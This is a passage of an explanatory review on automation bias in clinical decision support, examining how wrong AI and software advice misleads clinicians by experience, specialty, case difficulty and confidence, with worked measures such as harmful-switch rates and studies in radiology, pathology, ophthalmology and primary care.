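# Who is misled by wrong clinical decision support: the role of experience, specialty, case difficulty and confidence

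## What does it mean to be misled by decision support, and how is it measured?

Clinical decision support is software that offers a clinician a finding, a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a recommendation about a particular patient. Some of it is decades old, such as the program in an electrocardiogram (ECG) machine that prints a diagnosis above the heart tracing, or the alert that warns a doctor about a drug interaction. Newer systems mark possible cancers on mammograms, outline polyps on live colonoscopy video or answer a doctor's questions in ordinary prose. All of these make mistakes, and clinicians who would have been right on their own sometimes accept them. Studies disagree on whether trainees are more likely to be misled than consultants (the British term for fully trained specialists). Several have found no clear difference, and part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure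 being misled.

All 31 primary care health centres in Region Kronoberg, Sweden, use the same ECG system, which suggests a diagnosis for each tracing, such as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Doctors commonly treat atrial fibrillation with anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause bleeding. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) re-examined, in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, the ECGs of 988 patients for whom the software had reported atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm, atrial flutter, in the first half of 2016. The software was wrong for 89 of them. The notes of 77 of these patients included the doctor's own interpretation, which corrected the software in 41 cases and repeated its error in 36. Twelve patients started anticoagulants they did not need, though none had a major bleed on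 record. In nine cases the doctor asked a cardiologist, who identified the rhythm correctly every time.

To be misled, a clinician has to give up a correct judgement or miss something they would otherwise have caught. The Kronoberg notes can't show whether the software misled the 36 doctors, because they don't record what the doctors would have decided without it. Several of the tracings were hard to read, and a family doctor given a printout without the software's interpretation might also have called them atrial fibrillation.

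### Automation bias and the errors it produces

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a computer's suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. The idea developed in aviation research, and work in other fields still uses the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, for example, quotes it in the context of hiring. Automation bias includes commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong suggestion, and omission errors, in which a person misses something because the software did not flag it.

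*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that produced both omission and commission errors. The researchers asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Every patient's list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. In a third of the scenarios the alerts worked properly, in a third there were no alerts, and in a third the software failed to flag the dangerous medicine and gave a false alarm about a safe one. A student who prescribed the dangerous medicine made an omission error, and one who dropped the safe medicine after the false alarm made a commission error. The researchers had warned the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to check a drug reference, which was a click away.

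With the faulty alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine in 77.8% of scenarios (an omission error) and left out the safe one in 64.3% (a commission error). Without alerts, they missed the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of scenarios and left out the safe one in 7.4%. The faulty alerts therefore added about 29 percentage points of omission errors and 57 points of commission errors. Students would have made most of the omission errors even without the alerts.

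Over-reliance means following advice that one should have rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that one should have followed, but studies don't use either term consistently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, compares three scoring schemes. A clinician who starts out wrong and then adopts correct advice shows "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance", depending on the scheme. A published over-reliance rate may therefore include people who were right to follow the advice.

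A narrower term avoids the muddle. A harmful switch is a change from a correct initial answer to a wrong one after seeing advice.

### Experience, difficulty and confidence

A moderator is a factor that changes the size of an effect. Here the effect is the damage done by wrong advice, and experience moderates it if the damage is smaller for consultants than for trainees. Consultants are usually right more often than trainees, with or without the software, but a constant lead in accuracy doesn't show which group is more likely to follow wrong advice.

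"Experience" can mean years in practice, training grade or number of procedures performed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, 34 of which examined expertise. The studies defined experts differently, typically by years in practice or training level. An attending physician (the American counterpart of a consultant) might therefore be the expert in one comparison and the non-expert in another that included a subspecialist.

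The spread of experience within a study also matters. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to place themselves in one of four experience bands. Fifteen had more than 15 years in the field and only two had fewer than five, so comparisons by experience in this sample are largely between experienced pathologists and even more experienced ones.

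Task expertise is training in the particular task that a study tests. A family doctor with 25 years in practice has more experience than a junior cardiologist but is quite possibly less skilled at reading ECGs. Lindow and colleagues cite earlier work in which the ECG skills of primary-care residents (doctors in specialty training) did not improve over time. If that is typical, grouping family doctors by years in practice is close to irrelevant in a study that tests them on ECGs. Unaided accuracy, meaning how often a clinician is right on the same kind of case without decision support, is a more direct measure because it requires no assumption about what clinicians have learned from experience.

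The simplest measure of case difficulty is the share of clinicians who get a case wrong without help, but researchers often use a proxy. Lyell and colleagues varied complexity by the number of pieces of information in a scenario, such as conditions, test results, allergies and requested medicines. Simple scenarios had six and complex ones had seventeen. Without alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine in 45.8% of the simple scenarios and 48.3% of the complex ones, so the complex scenarios were hardly more difficult. The experiment found no effect of complexity on automation bias, but this result does not show how case difficulty affects it.

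Studies usually measure confidence by asking clinicians to rate it. Rosbach and colleagues asked participants to rate theirs from 1 to 5 after every estimate, both with and without the software's help. The average rose from 3.30 without help to 3.64 with it. A rating given without help describes the clinician's own view, while one given with help may partly reflect the advice. Neither shows whether the confidence is deserved. That requires measuring confidence calibration, which is how closely a clinician's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A radiologist who is 90% sure of their reading on each of 100 films but right on only 70 is poorly calibrated.

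When the task is to find disease, accuracy also has to be divided into sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a reader or test picks up, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader or test correctly clears. Sensitivity falls when a reader follows software that has missed a cancer, and specificity falls when a reader accepts its false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a large Swedish trial of mammography screening in which sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard reading, while specificity was 98.5% in both arms. Overall accuracy can hide missed cancers almost completely because disease is rare in screening. If six of 1,000 women have cancer, a reader who cleared everyone would miss all six and still be right 99.4% of the time.

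### Who answers first

In a human-first reading, the clinician answers before seeing the advice and may then revise the answer. In an AI-first reading, the clinician sees the advice from the start. Much everyday decision support is AI-first, including the diagnosis printed at the top of an ECG. Some of the best-known experiments are also AI-first, including Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment.

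In an AI-first reading, the clinician sees the software's advice before judging the case, so a wrong answer after wrong advice doesn't show whether the advice misled them or they would have made the same mistake alone. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to all measures that count how often the clinician's final answer matches the software's, because clinicians can agree with the software without being influenced by it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes in its definition of reliance that the person has first made their own prediction. Of the 18 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues that recorded what clinicians did with advice, eight measured agreement and seven measured whether clinicians changed their answers. Only 13 of all 45 studies in the review analysed right and wrong advice separately.

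A control condition without advice solves part of the problem. Lindow and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues in which internal medicine residents read ECGs with and without the computer's interpretation. On ECGs the computer had misread, residents were right 57% of the time without its interpretation and 48% of the time with it. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by a net nine percentage points. This average can't distinguish nine harmful switches per hundred readings from fifteen harmful switches offset by six cases in which an odd-looking printout made a resident look again and get it right.

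Detecting a harmful switch requires two answers from the same clinician on the same case. The human-first design collects both within minutes. Researchers can also collect the unaided answer on a separate day. In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task with software two weeks later. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists also read cases with and without AI. Of 5,264 aided readings, 82.2% confirmed a diagnosis that had been right unaided, and 9.1% corrected one that had been wrong. The remaining 460 or so were wrong, and researchers can use the paired unaided readings to identify which of these replaced a correct diagnosis.

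Separate readings have their own weakness, because people do not always give the same answer to the same image two weeks apart, even without software. Someone who did unusually well the first time will also tend to do slightly worse the second (regression to the mean). Some apparent harmful switches are therefore not caused by the software. A third reading, again unaided, would show how many, but Rosbach and colleagues did not include one.

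Human-first reading largely avoids the wobble but may change the behaviour it is meant to record, because a clinician who has committed to an answer might defend it. It is also a poor way to study omission errors, since a radiologist who has already searched the whole film unaided has less reason to skip an area because the software marked nothing there. The evidence on how much the order matters is mixed. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis with AI, found overall scores of 85% when clinicians saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second, a difference well within chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. The trial measured total performance, not performance when the AI was wrong, which is when the order would probably matter most. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) compared the two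 orders in radiology and found that requiring a provisional decision did not lengthen the task.

### One set of answers, three results

Suppose a trainee and a consultant each read 20 cases on which the software's advice is wrong. Without the advice, the trainee would be right on 12 and the consultant on 18. After seeing it, the trainee stays right on 6 and the consultant on 12. For simplicity, assume that wrong advice never turns a wrong answer into a right one.

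| | Right unaided | Right after wrong advice (final accuracy) | Loss of accuracy | Harmful-switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | 12 of 20 (60%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 30 points | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Consultant | 18 of 20 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 30 points | 6 of 18 (33%) |

The trainee and the consultant are equally susceptible when measured by loss of accuracy, since wrong advice led each of them to get six more cases wrong. The trainee has the worse harmful-switch rate, having abandoned half of their correct answers, compared with a third for the consultant. The trainee looks even worse on final accuracy, with half the consultant's score.

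These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The loss is the relevant measure for a hospital that wants to know how many extra errors faulty software will cause. The harmful-switch rate is closer to what most people mean by being easily led, because it measures how often clinicians who had the right answer abandoned it. Final accuracy mostly reflects skill. The consultant was 30 points ahead of the trainee both before and after the advice. An AI-first study with no control condition could therefore report 30% accuracy for trainees and 60% for consultants, and conclude that wrong advice misleads trainees more, when it had only found that consultants are better at the job.

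Other measures give different results. Campagner and colleagues score automation bias as an odds ratio, the odds of a harmful switch divided by the odds of correctly keeping the original answer, both calculated over all cases. With the figures above, the ratio is 1.0 for the trainee and 0.29 for the consultant.

Loss of accuracy can understate how often people with very low initial accuracy are misled. A novice who would get only 2 of the 20 cases right unaided, and who followed the wrong advice every time, would lose 10 points. That is a third of the consultant's loss, so the novice would look the most robust of the three. This is a floor effect, in which accuracy starts so low that wrong advice can hardly reduce it. The novice's harmful-switch rate of 2 out of 2 would reveal the problem, but a rate based on two cases is too imprecise to be of much use. Campagner and colleagues raise this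 objection to such conditional rates in general, because they rest on fewer observations and so have wider margins of error. Even for the trainee in the table, one case either way changes the rate by 8 points.

The 50% and 33% rates also describe different sets of cases. The trainee's 12 correct answers were probably on the easier cases, while the consultant's 18 included some hard ones. If wrong advice changes correct answers more often on hard cases, comparing the two rates is slightly unfair to the consultant.

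A published rate of automation bias depends on which estimates are included in the denominator. Rosbach and colleagues report a rate of 7%, from 38 harmful switches in 560 aided estimates. But the 560 include estimates where the software was right and others where the participant was already wrong, and a harmful switch could not occur in either case. If, say, only 140 estimates were at risk, the same 38 switches would give a rate of 27%. The rate also depends on the cut-off for a correct answer. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, a threshold for one kind of DNA test, so a change from 24% to 26% could count as a harmful switch, while a change from 90% to 40% would not. For their analysis of experience and confidence, the researchers therefore used a continuous measure, the distance a person moved towards the software's number. This measure is more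 sensitive, but it counts movement towards both good and bad advice, so it describes reliance on software in general.

Finally, whether wrong advice appears to mislead clinicians can depend on which decision is measured. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 residents read the same ECG, some with a false computer report of acute ischaemia (too little blood reaching the heart muscle) and others with no report. The false report did not significantly change how they interpreted the ECG, but 30% of those who received it recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of those who did not. Comparing only interpretations would have missed this difference, though its size may differ for other ECGs because the experiment used only one.

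## Do wrong AI suggestions mislead junior radiologists more than senior ones?

Much of the evidence that wrong AI suggestions mislead junior radiologists more than senior ones comes from a single mammography experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The researchers simulated the system, so they controlled when it would be wrong.

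The categories come from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), a standard scale for summing up a mammogram. Category 1 means nothing to report, and category 2 means a benign finding. Category 3 is "probably benign", with a chance of cancer of no more than 2%, and usually leads to another scan in about six months. Category 4 is suspicious, with a chance of cancer between 2% and 95%, and category 5 means that cancer is almost certain. Both normally lead to a biopsy. Some errors therefore matter much more than others. Confusing a 1 with a 2 changes little for the woman, but calling a 3 a 4 normally means she has a biopsy instead of a follow-up scan.

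### The Cologne experiment

The suggested category was right on all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but wrong on 12 of the next 40. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, a trade-press report on the experiment, gives the size of each group and its average time spent reading mammograms.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
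|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Average mammography experience | 5 months | 13 months | 10.8 years |
| Correct when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Gap | 59.9 points | 56.5 points | 36.8 points |
| Bias score when the suggestion was too high | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Of the 12 mammograms with wrong AI suggestions, inexperienced radiologists categorised two or three correctly, and very experienced radiologists five or six. Dratsch expected the inexperienced radiologists to do badly, but he called it surprising that the very experienced ones also did worse, in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

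The gap is almost the same for inexperienced radiologists as for moderately experienced ones, who had read mammograms for just over a year. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives longer averages of 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years for the three groups, presumably counting all radiology experience. Only the five most experienced radiologists have a clear advantage, which is too large to attribute to chance given how little the scores varied within each group. Those five may also differ from their colleagues in ways other than experience, since radiologists who stay in breast imaging for a decade have probably chosen it and are probably good at it.

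The bias score shows more of a gradient with experience. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more than either other group, although the comparison with the moderately experienced only just reached significance (p = 0.044). In a clinic, this kind of commission error would lead to extra scans and biopsies for healthy women.

The table also shows how often radiologists overruled correct suggestions, since anyone who gave the wrong category after a correct suggestion must have overruled it. The inexperienced did this 20.3% of the time and the very experienced 17.7%, so the very experienced were no more inclined to reject good advice. When the suggestion was wrong, the inexperienced replaced it with the correct category 19.8% of the time and the very experienced 45.5%. The inexperienced therefore corrected wrong suggestions about as often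 as they overruled correct ones, while the very experienced were much better at telling the two apart.

These results don't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. The researchers acknowledged this limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the other 28. Even if they were equally hard, each gap would combine the benefit of right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

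The published figures fit different assumptions about how accurate the radiologists would have been without AI, and these assumptions lead to different answers. Suppose the inexperienced radiologists would have been correct on 50% of mammograms and the very experienced on 76%. Right suggestions would then have raised accuracy by 30 percentage points for the inexperienced and only 6 for the very experienced, while wrong suggestions would have lowered it by about 30 points for both groups. The inexperienced would still have had the higher harmful-switch rate (about 60% against 40%). If both groups would instead have scored 76% alone, wrong suggestions would have lowered accuracy by 56 points for the inexperienced and 30 for the very experienced.

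The effect is also unlikely to be the same size in a clinic. As Sánchez points out, an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in use, and the radiologists' answers affected no patients.

### False alarms on brain scans

A smaller study did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists in Munich to look for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst, on 20 scans. Three were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology experience, three were board-certified radiologists and three were board-certified neuroradiologists. Each read every scan twice, once with a commercial AI system and once without, on average 45 days apart. On ten of the scans, the AI system had marked at least one harmless structure, such as a loop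 in a vessel, as an aneurysm.

Without the software, the three groups judged these harmless spots almost identically. The residents were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings, the general radiologists in 18 and the neuroradiologists in 19. With the false marks on screen, the residents were certain in only 7, the general radiologists in 14 and the neuroradiologists still in 19. Most of the ratings that rose had started at "certainly not present", so the marks mostly swayed readers who had been certain. The residents also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the false findings, up from 9, while the other two groups' recommendations hardly changed.

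All three groups had the same unaided accuracy, so a difference there can't explain the result, as it might in the Cologne study. This makes the study the better evidence that false alarms sway juniors more, but it is small. Thirty readings from three people on ten scans are not 30 independent observations, and one suggestible resident could produce much of the effect. Kim and colleagues also tested each group separately and did not test whether the groups differed. The most experienced readers were also the specialists, so the study can't separate the effect of experience from that of specialty. Gaube and colleagues made that comparison with chest X-rays.

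Tests may also understate how much wrong AI suggestions affect what senior radiologists do in practice. Some of the more experienced readers told the researchers that, for fear of legal trouble, they might order a follow-up scan for a spot the AI had marked even if they thought an aneurysm improbable. The patient would then get an unnecessary scan even though the AI had not changed the radiologist's mind.

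### Cancers that the software did not mark

Many of the Munich readers assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about aneurysms it might miss. The study did not test whether this confidence was justified, since it did not select any scans in which the software had missed an aneurysm. A University of Nottingham group tested this kind of failure in mammography and found that median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed a cancer.

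Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme as they read 60 cases, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial system that outlined suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the software had got wrong. It had missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14. These details come from the conference abstract, *Automation bias in action*; the full paper appeared in *Radiology* on 14 July 2026.

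The typical reader found ten of the 14 cancers the software missed (71%) when reading alone, but five or six (39%) with the software running. The additional misses are omission errors, and most are probably harmful switches in effect, since the same readers had caught the cancers six weeks before.

Readers judged the 14 normal mammograms that the software had wrongly marked more accurately with the marks than without them, and specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram with three false marks. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman for more tests when they read it without the software, but only two did when they saw the marks. The researchers suggest that readers can dismiss false marks, but this doesn't explain why the marks would improve their performance.

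Readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round. Because everyone used the AI in that round, such a shift would look like an effect of the software. It would raise specificity and lower sensitivity. Recalls fell by 18 points on the normal mammograms and by 32 on the missed cancers, so a general shift could account for much of the headline figure, though probably not all of it. Having half the readers start with the AI would have shown whether this happened.

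The eye tracking modestly supports the idea that readers searched less. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without, a difference of about one fixation over a half-minute reading. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, an opinion piece by Pesapane, treats the eye tracking as the explanation for the missed cancers, but so small a difference is weak evidence for that. It is still plausible that readers searched less. RSNA (2025) publicised an earlier eye-tracking study in which AI made radiologists more accurate and helped them focus more on suspicious areas. If marks attract the eye, an unmarked cancer may well get less attention.

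Wrong AI suggestions misled these readers even though they had a median of 14 years' experience, with the middle half having between 7 and 25. The abstract reports no result by experience, and the group contained few juniors, so the study can't show whether trainees would have done worse. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers had little previous exposure to AI. More familiarity with the software might have helped them recognise its failures, or it might have made them more complacent. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warned that even experienced readers who are used to a good system might not notice when an update makes it worse.

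The results that most clearly favour seniors, from Cologne and Munich, both involve suggestions that were too alarming. The Nottingham readers also handled false alarms well but did badly when the software missed a finding. Experience may therefore protect against false alarms much better than against missed findings. A radiologist who has seen hundreds of vessel loops can recognise one that the software has wrongly marked, but that experience doesn't help with a spot they never look at.

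### Students and qualified radiographers

Radiographers take X-rays, and in Britain some also report on the images. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recruited 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers for an online test with X-rays of fingers, hands, wrists and arms. Each participant received three examinations at random from a set of 21. They first said whether each image showed an abnormality, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally its yes-or-no diagnosis and percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

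When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points among students (from 59.0% to 49.4%) and by 4.3 among qualified radiographers (from 68.6% to 64.3%). The difference between the groups is based on few answers. The qualified group gave only 39 final answers on examinations that the AI had got wrong, so 4.3 points is fewer than two answers. The percentages are also averages across examinations, and the difference is much smaller when every answer counts equally, with falls of 6.4 points for students and 4.1 for radiographers. The before and after figures are not fully comparable either, because participants judged single images at the start and whole examinations at the end.

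The students' overall accuracy before any help was also close to chance, at 49.9% on a yes-or-no question. Many of them were in their first year, and over 40% of all participants did the test on a phone. Some of the correct answers that students later gave up were probably lucky guesses, which people abandon more easily than answers they have reasons for.

There is firmer evidence that students changed their minds more. They reported doing so in 32.7% of cases after seeing the AI's diagnosis, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers, a statistically significant difference. They also trusted the system more while using it (3.5 versus 3.0 on a five-point scale). But changing one's mind can also mean correcting a mistake. When the AI was right, students gained 13.0 points and qualified radiographers gained 14.7.

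Students therefore lost more accuracy when the AI was wrong, without gaining more when it was right. Even though the software was wrong on 43% of the examinations, accuracy still rose overall, by 4.4 points for students and 7.5 points for qualified radiographers. These figures suggest that the AI would have to be right roughly 42% of the time to avoid lowering students' overall accuracy, and roughly 23% of the time for qualified radiographers.

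### Whether the people who gain most also risk most

Emergency doctors often have to spot a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, on a chest X-ray with no radiologist available. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) asked 231 emergency doctors in Türkiye to judge 20 X-rays, half with a pneumothorax, before and after seeing the AI's output. They conclude that junior doctors benefit most from a correct alert and can also be harmed most by an incorrect one.

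Their own experiment could test only the first half of this claim, because the AI was right on every X-ray they used, and the results gave that half mixed support. Recent graduates responded most strongly to the software, with the share of cases in which they wanted a CT scan rising by 25.3 percentage points, compared with 12.8 to 14.3 points among doctors with more years in practice. But detection improved by almost the same amount at every grade. The researchers counted a pneumothorax as caught if the doctor saw it at first or asked for a CT after the AI's output. For subtle cases, the share caught rose by 29.7 points among general practitioners, 31.9 among residents and 29.4 among specialists.

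General practitioners, the least specialised group, wanted many of their extra CT scans for obvious cases. Their CT requests rose by 36.6 points when the pneumothorax was large, although doctors overall had already recognised about 93% of these cases unaided. All the CT figures are unreliable because the questionnaire had no option for "the AI made me decide to order a scan", and 30.2% of the paired answers contradicted each other. Excluding the contradictory answers cuts the overall rise in CT requests from 18.6 points to 5.1.

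Cırıl and colleagues base their claim that juniors gain most on a Taiwanese experiment with a clearer result. In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 18 readers rate 125 chest X-rays without AI and again with it a month later. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen X-ray with a pneumothorax as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

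Radiographers with less than a year's experience improved from 0.607 to 0.837, and doctors in their first postgraduate training from 0.711 to 0.832. Board-certified radiologists improved from 0.908 to 0.933. Juniors as a group benefited significantly more (p = 0.03).

This is partly because the radiologists had less than 0.1 left to gain. The software alone scored 0.965, so every group would have done better by this measure if it had copied the AI. In such a test, the readers who start with the lowest scores and defer most will improve most, and the harm from deferring to wrong suggestions barely shows. Ho and colleagues do not report separate results for the X-rays that the AI got wrong. They do describe a normal X-ray with a skin fold that resembles a pneumothorax, on which some junior radiographers insisted on the wrong diagnosis even with AI assistance, so juniors do not always defer.

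Other studies of gains from AI assistance provide weaker evidence of the same pattern. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, includes 13 studies with usable data on individual readers. Several showed larger gains among less experienced readers, but many of the experience groups in those studies consisted of one person. Yu and colleagues, however, studied 140 radiologists and found that experience was a poor predictor of who benefits.

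Cırıl and colleagues cite the Cologne experiment to support the claim that junior radiologists are most at risk. The experiment can't support that claim, because the gaps it reports combine the gain from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Only a study that measures both in the same people, against an unaided reading, can test whether those who gain more are also harmed more.

In the Munich study, the residents gained more from the software than the neuroradiologists did, but they may also have lost more. With the software, the residents found every aneurysm, compared with 69% without it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although with so few readings this could be chance. The neuroradiologists had little to gain and lost nothing. In the test by Rainey and colleagues, student and qualified radiographers gained about equally, which doesn't fit this pattern.

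*Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026) also shows no sign that wrong suggestions mislead junior doctors more. It compared three residents with three specialists, all intensive-care doctors in Tokyo, on X-rays of patients lying down, which are hard to read. The software found only 61% of the pneumothoraces, yet the residents' sensitivity rose from 46.8% to 57.3%, with no significant change in specificity. The specialists' sensitivity barely changed, but their specificity rose from 90.9% to 95.6%, probably because they withdrew some false alarms when the software marked nothing. The doctors had recorded an answer before seeing the software's output, which may be why its many misses did not lower their sensitivity as they did in Nottingham. The averages could still hide some harmful switches that correct ones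 outnumbered.

Juniors tend to gain more from AI, mostly because they have more room to improve, and the best evidence on false alarms suggests that their risk is larger too. For missed findings, however, the largest losses may fall on the most skilled, because AI can only make readers miss what they would have found unaided (a floor effect). The Nottingham readers typically found ten of the 14 unaided and so could lose up to ten, while a trainee who would have found three could lose at most three. Povyakalo and colleagues found this pattern for difficult cancers in a reanalysis of a study of computer-aided detection (CAD), an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms.

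## Does experience protect clinicians in other fields of medicine?

Outside radiology, the idea that experience protects people from bad computer advice goes back at least to 1998, when Arnold and Sutton argued in their "theory of technology dominance" that people with little experience of a task are the most likely to rely too much on software that helps with it. Friedman, Elstein and colleagues compared medical students, residents and faculty physicians in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (1999), a study of two diagnostic programs at several sites. Doctors typed findings into programs of that generation, which returned a list of possible diagnoses.

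Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt included this study in their 2012 review of automation bias. According to Rosbach and colleagues, the review found a harmful switch rate of 6% to 11% across several specialties. Dreiseitl and Binder found in 2005 that less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when software disagreed with it. This fits the theory, but revising a diagnosis is a mistake only if the original diagnosis was right.

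In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues tested how image-reading AI affected readers with widely varying experience of skin lesions. The least experienced gained most from good advice, but faulty advice misled readers at every level, including experts. Jackson and colleagues, whose scoping review covers the study, add that its experts followed the AI less often than other readers did. They also quote its recommendation that experts who are confident of a diagnosis should "ignore AI-based support or not use it at all", which would protect them from faulty advice but also prevent the AI from correcting their mistakes.

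### Pathology and eye disease

Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathology professionals depended less on AI when estimating the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. They scored dependence from 0 to 1 by taking the size of the change between a participant's first and final estimates and dividing it by that change plus the remaining gap between the final estimate and the AI's. Someone who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has moved 10 points and is still 10 points away, so the score is 0.5.

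The average score was 0.51. Each step up the four experience bands was associated with a score 0.06 lower, so someone with more than 15 years in the field would score about 0.18 lower than someone with fewer than five years and the same confidence ratings. Limiting participants to ten seconds per image raised the average from 0.48 to 0.54, about the same as the difference between adjacent experience bands.

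Part of this effect may be unrelated to the software's advice. The score counts movement in any direction, so a participant who went from 20% to 10% after seeing the software's estimate of 40% would score 0.25 despite moving away from it. Pathologists whose estimates vary more over the two weeks between readings will also seem more dependent on the software, and experienced pathologists' estimates may well vary less.

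The 7% rate reflects 38 harmful switches. In another 29 cases, siding with the AI corrected a wrong answer. Rosbach and colleagues don't break down the 38 by experience, so their study shows that experienced pathologists moved less towards the AI, but not that the AI misled them less.

A study of eye disease found a much larger difference between trainees and experts in how often they deferred to the AI. In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025), 33 ophthalmologists diagnosed 154 retinal photographs covering 21 conditions. They gave a first diagnosis, then saw the five diseases the AI ranked most likely, the abnormalities it had detected and a heatmap of their locations. When the AI's top suggestion conflicted with the first diagnosis, trainees changed their answer 75.4% of the time and experts 42.6%.

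These percentages combine disagreements where the AI was right with ones where it was wrong, and the mix differed between the two groups. Unaided, trainees were right on only 51.5% of the photographs. Experts' accuracy rose by 14.1% (apparently in relative terms) to between 72% and 76%, so they must have started at roughly 63% to 67%. A trainee who disagrees with the AI is therefore more likely to be wrong than an expert who does, and should change their answer more often.

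Across all the doctors, 70.4% of changes replaced a wrong diagnosis with the right one, 6.3% were harmful switches, and 23.3% still left the doctor with a wrong diagnosis. Guo and colleagues don't give these figures by experience, so it's unclear whether the trainees made more than their share of the harmful switches.

### Ear infections

The clearest breakdown of harmful switches by experience comes from Swedish primary care. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 medical students and doctors. A third of the eardrums were normal, a third had acute otitis media (a middle-ear infection often treated with antibiotics), and a third had otitis media with effusion (fluid behind the eardrum without an acute infection). Participants had 30 seconds for each picture. They then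 saw the same pictures in a new order, with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI. One of the researchers had made up these probabilities, which favoured the right diagnosis for 18 pictures and a wrong one for three.

Hedman and colleagues summarise the harm from wrong advice as an automation-bias ratio and the failure to use correct advice as an aversion ratio. They describe both in words, and the counts they publish fit these formulas:

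- Automation-bias ratio = correct answers given up after wrong advice ÷ correct answers kept despite wrong advice. Overall, this was 174 ÷ 148, or about 1.2.
- Aversion ratio = wrong answers that stayed wrong despite correct advice ÷ wrong answers put right after correct advice. Overall, this was 746 ÷ 784, or about 0.95 (the published figure is 0.94).

A ratio *r* of this kind is easier to interpret as a percentage, *r* ÷ (1 + *r*). For example, an automation-bias ratio of 1.2 means participants gave up about 54% of their correct answers when the advice was wrong. The table shows both forms for each level of experience.

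| | Medical students | Up to 5 years | 6–10 years | 11 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 78 | 74 | 34 |
| Automation-bias ratio | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Correct answers given up after wrong advice | 58% | 55% | 52% | 47% |
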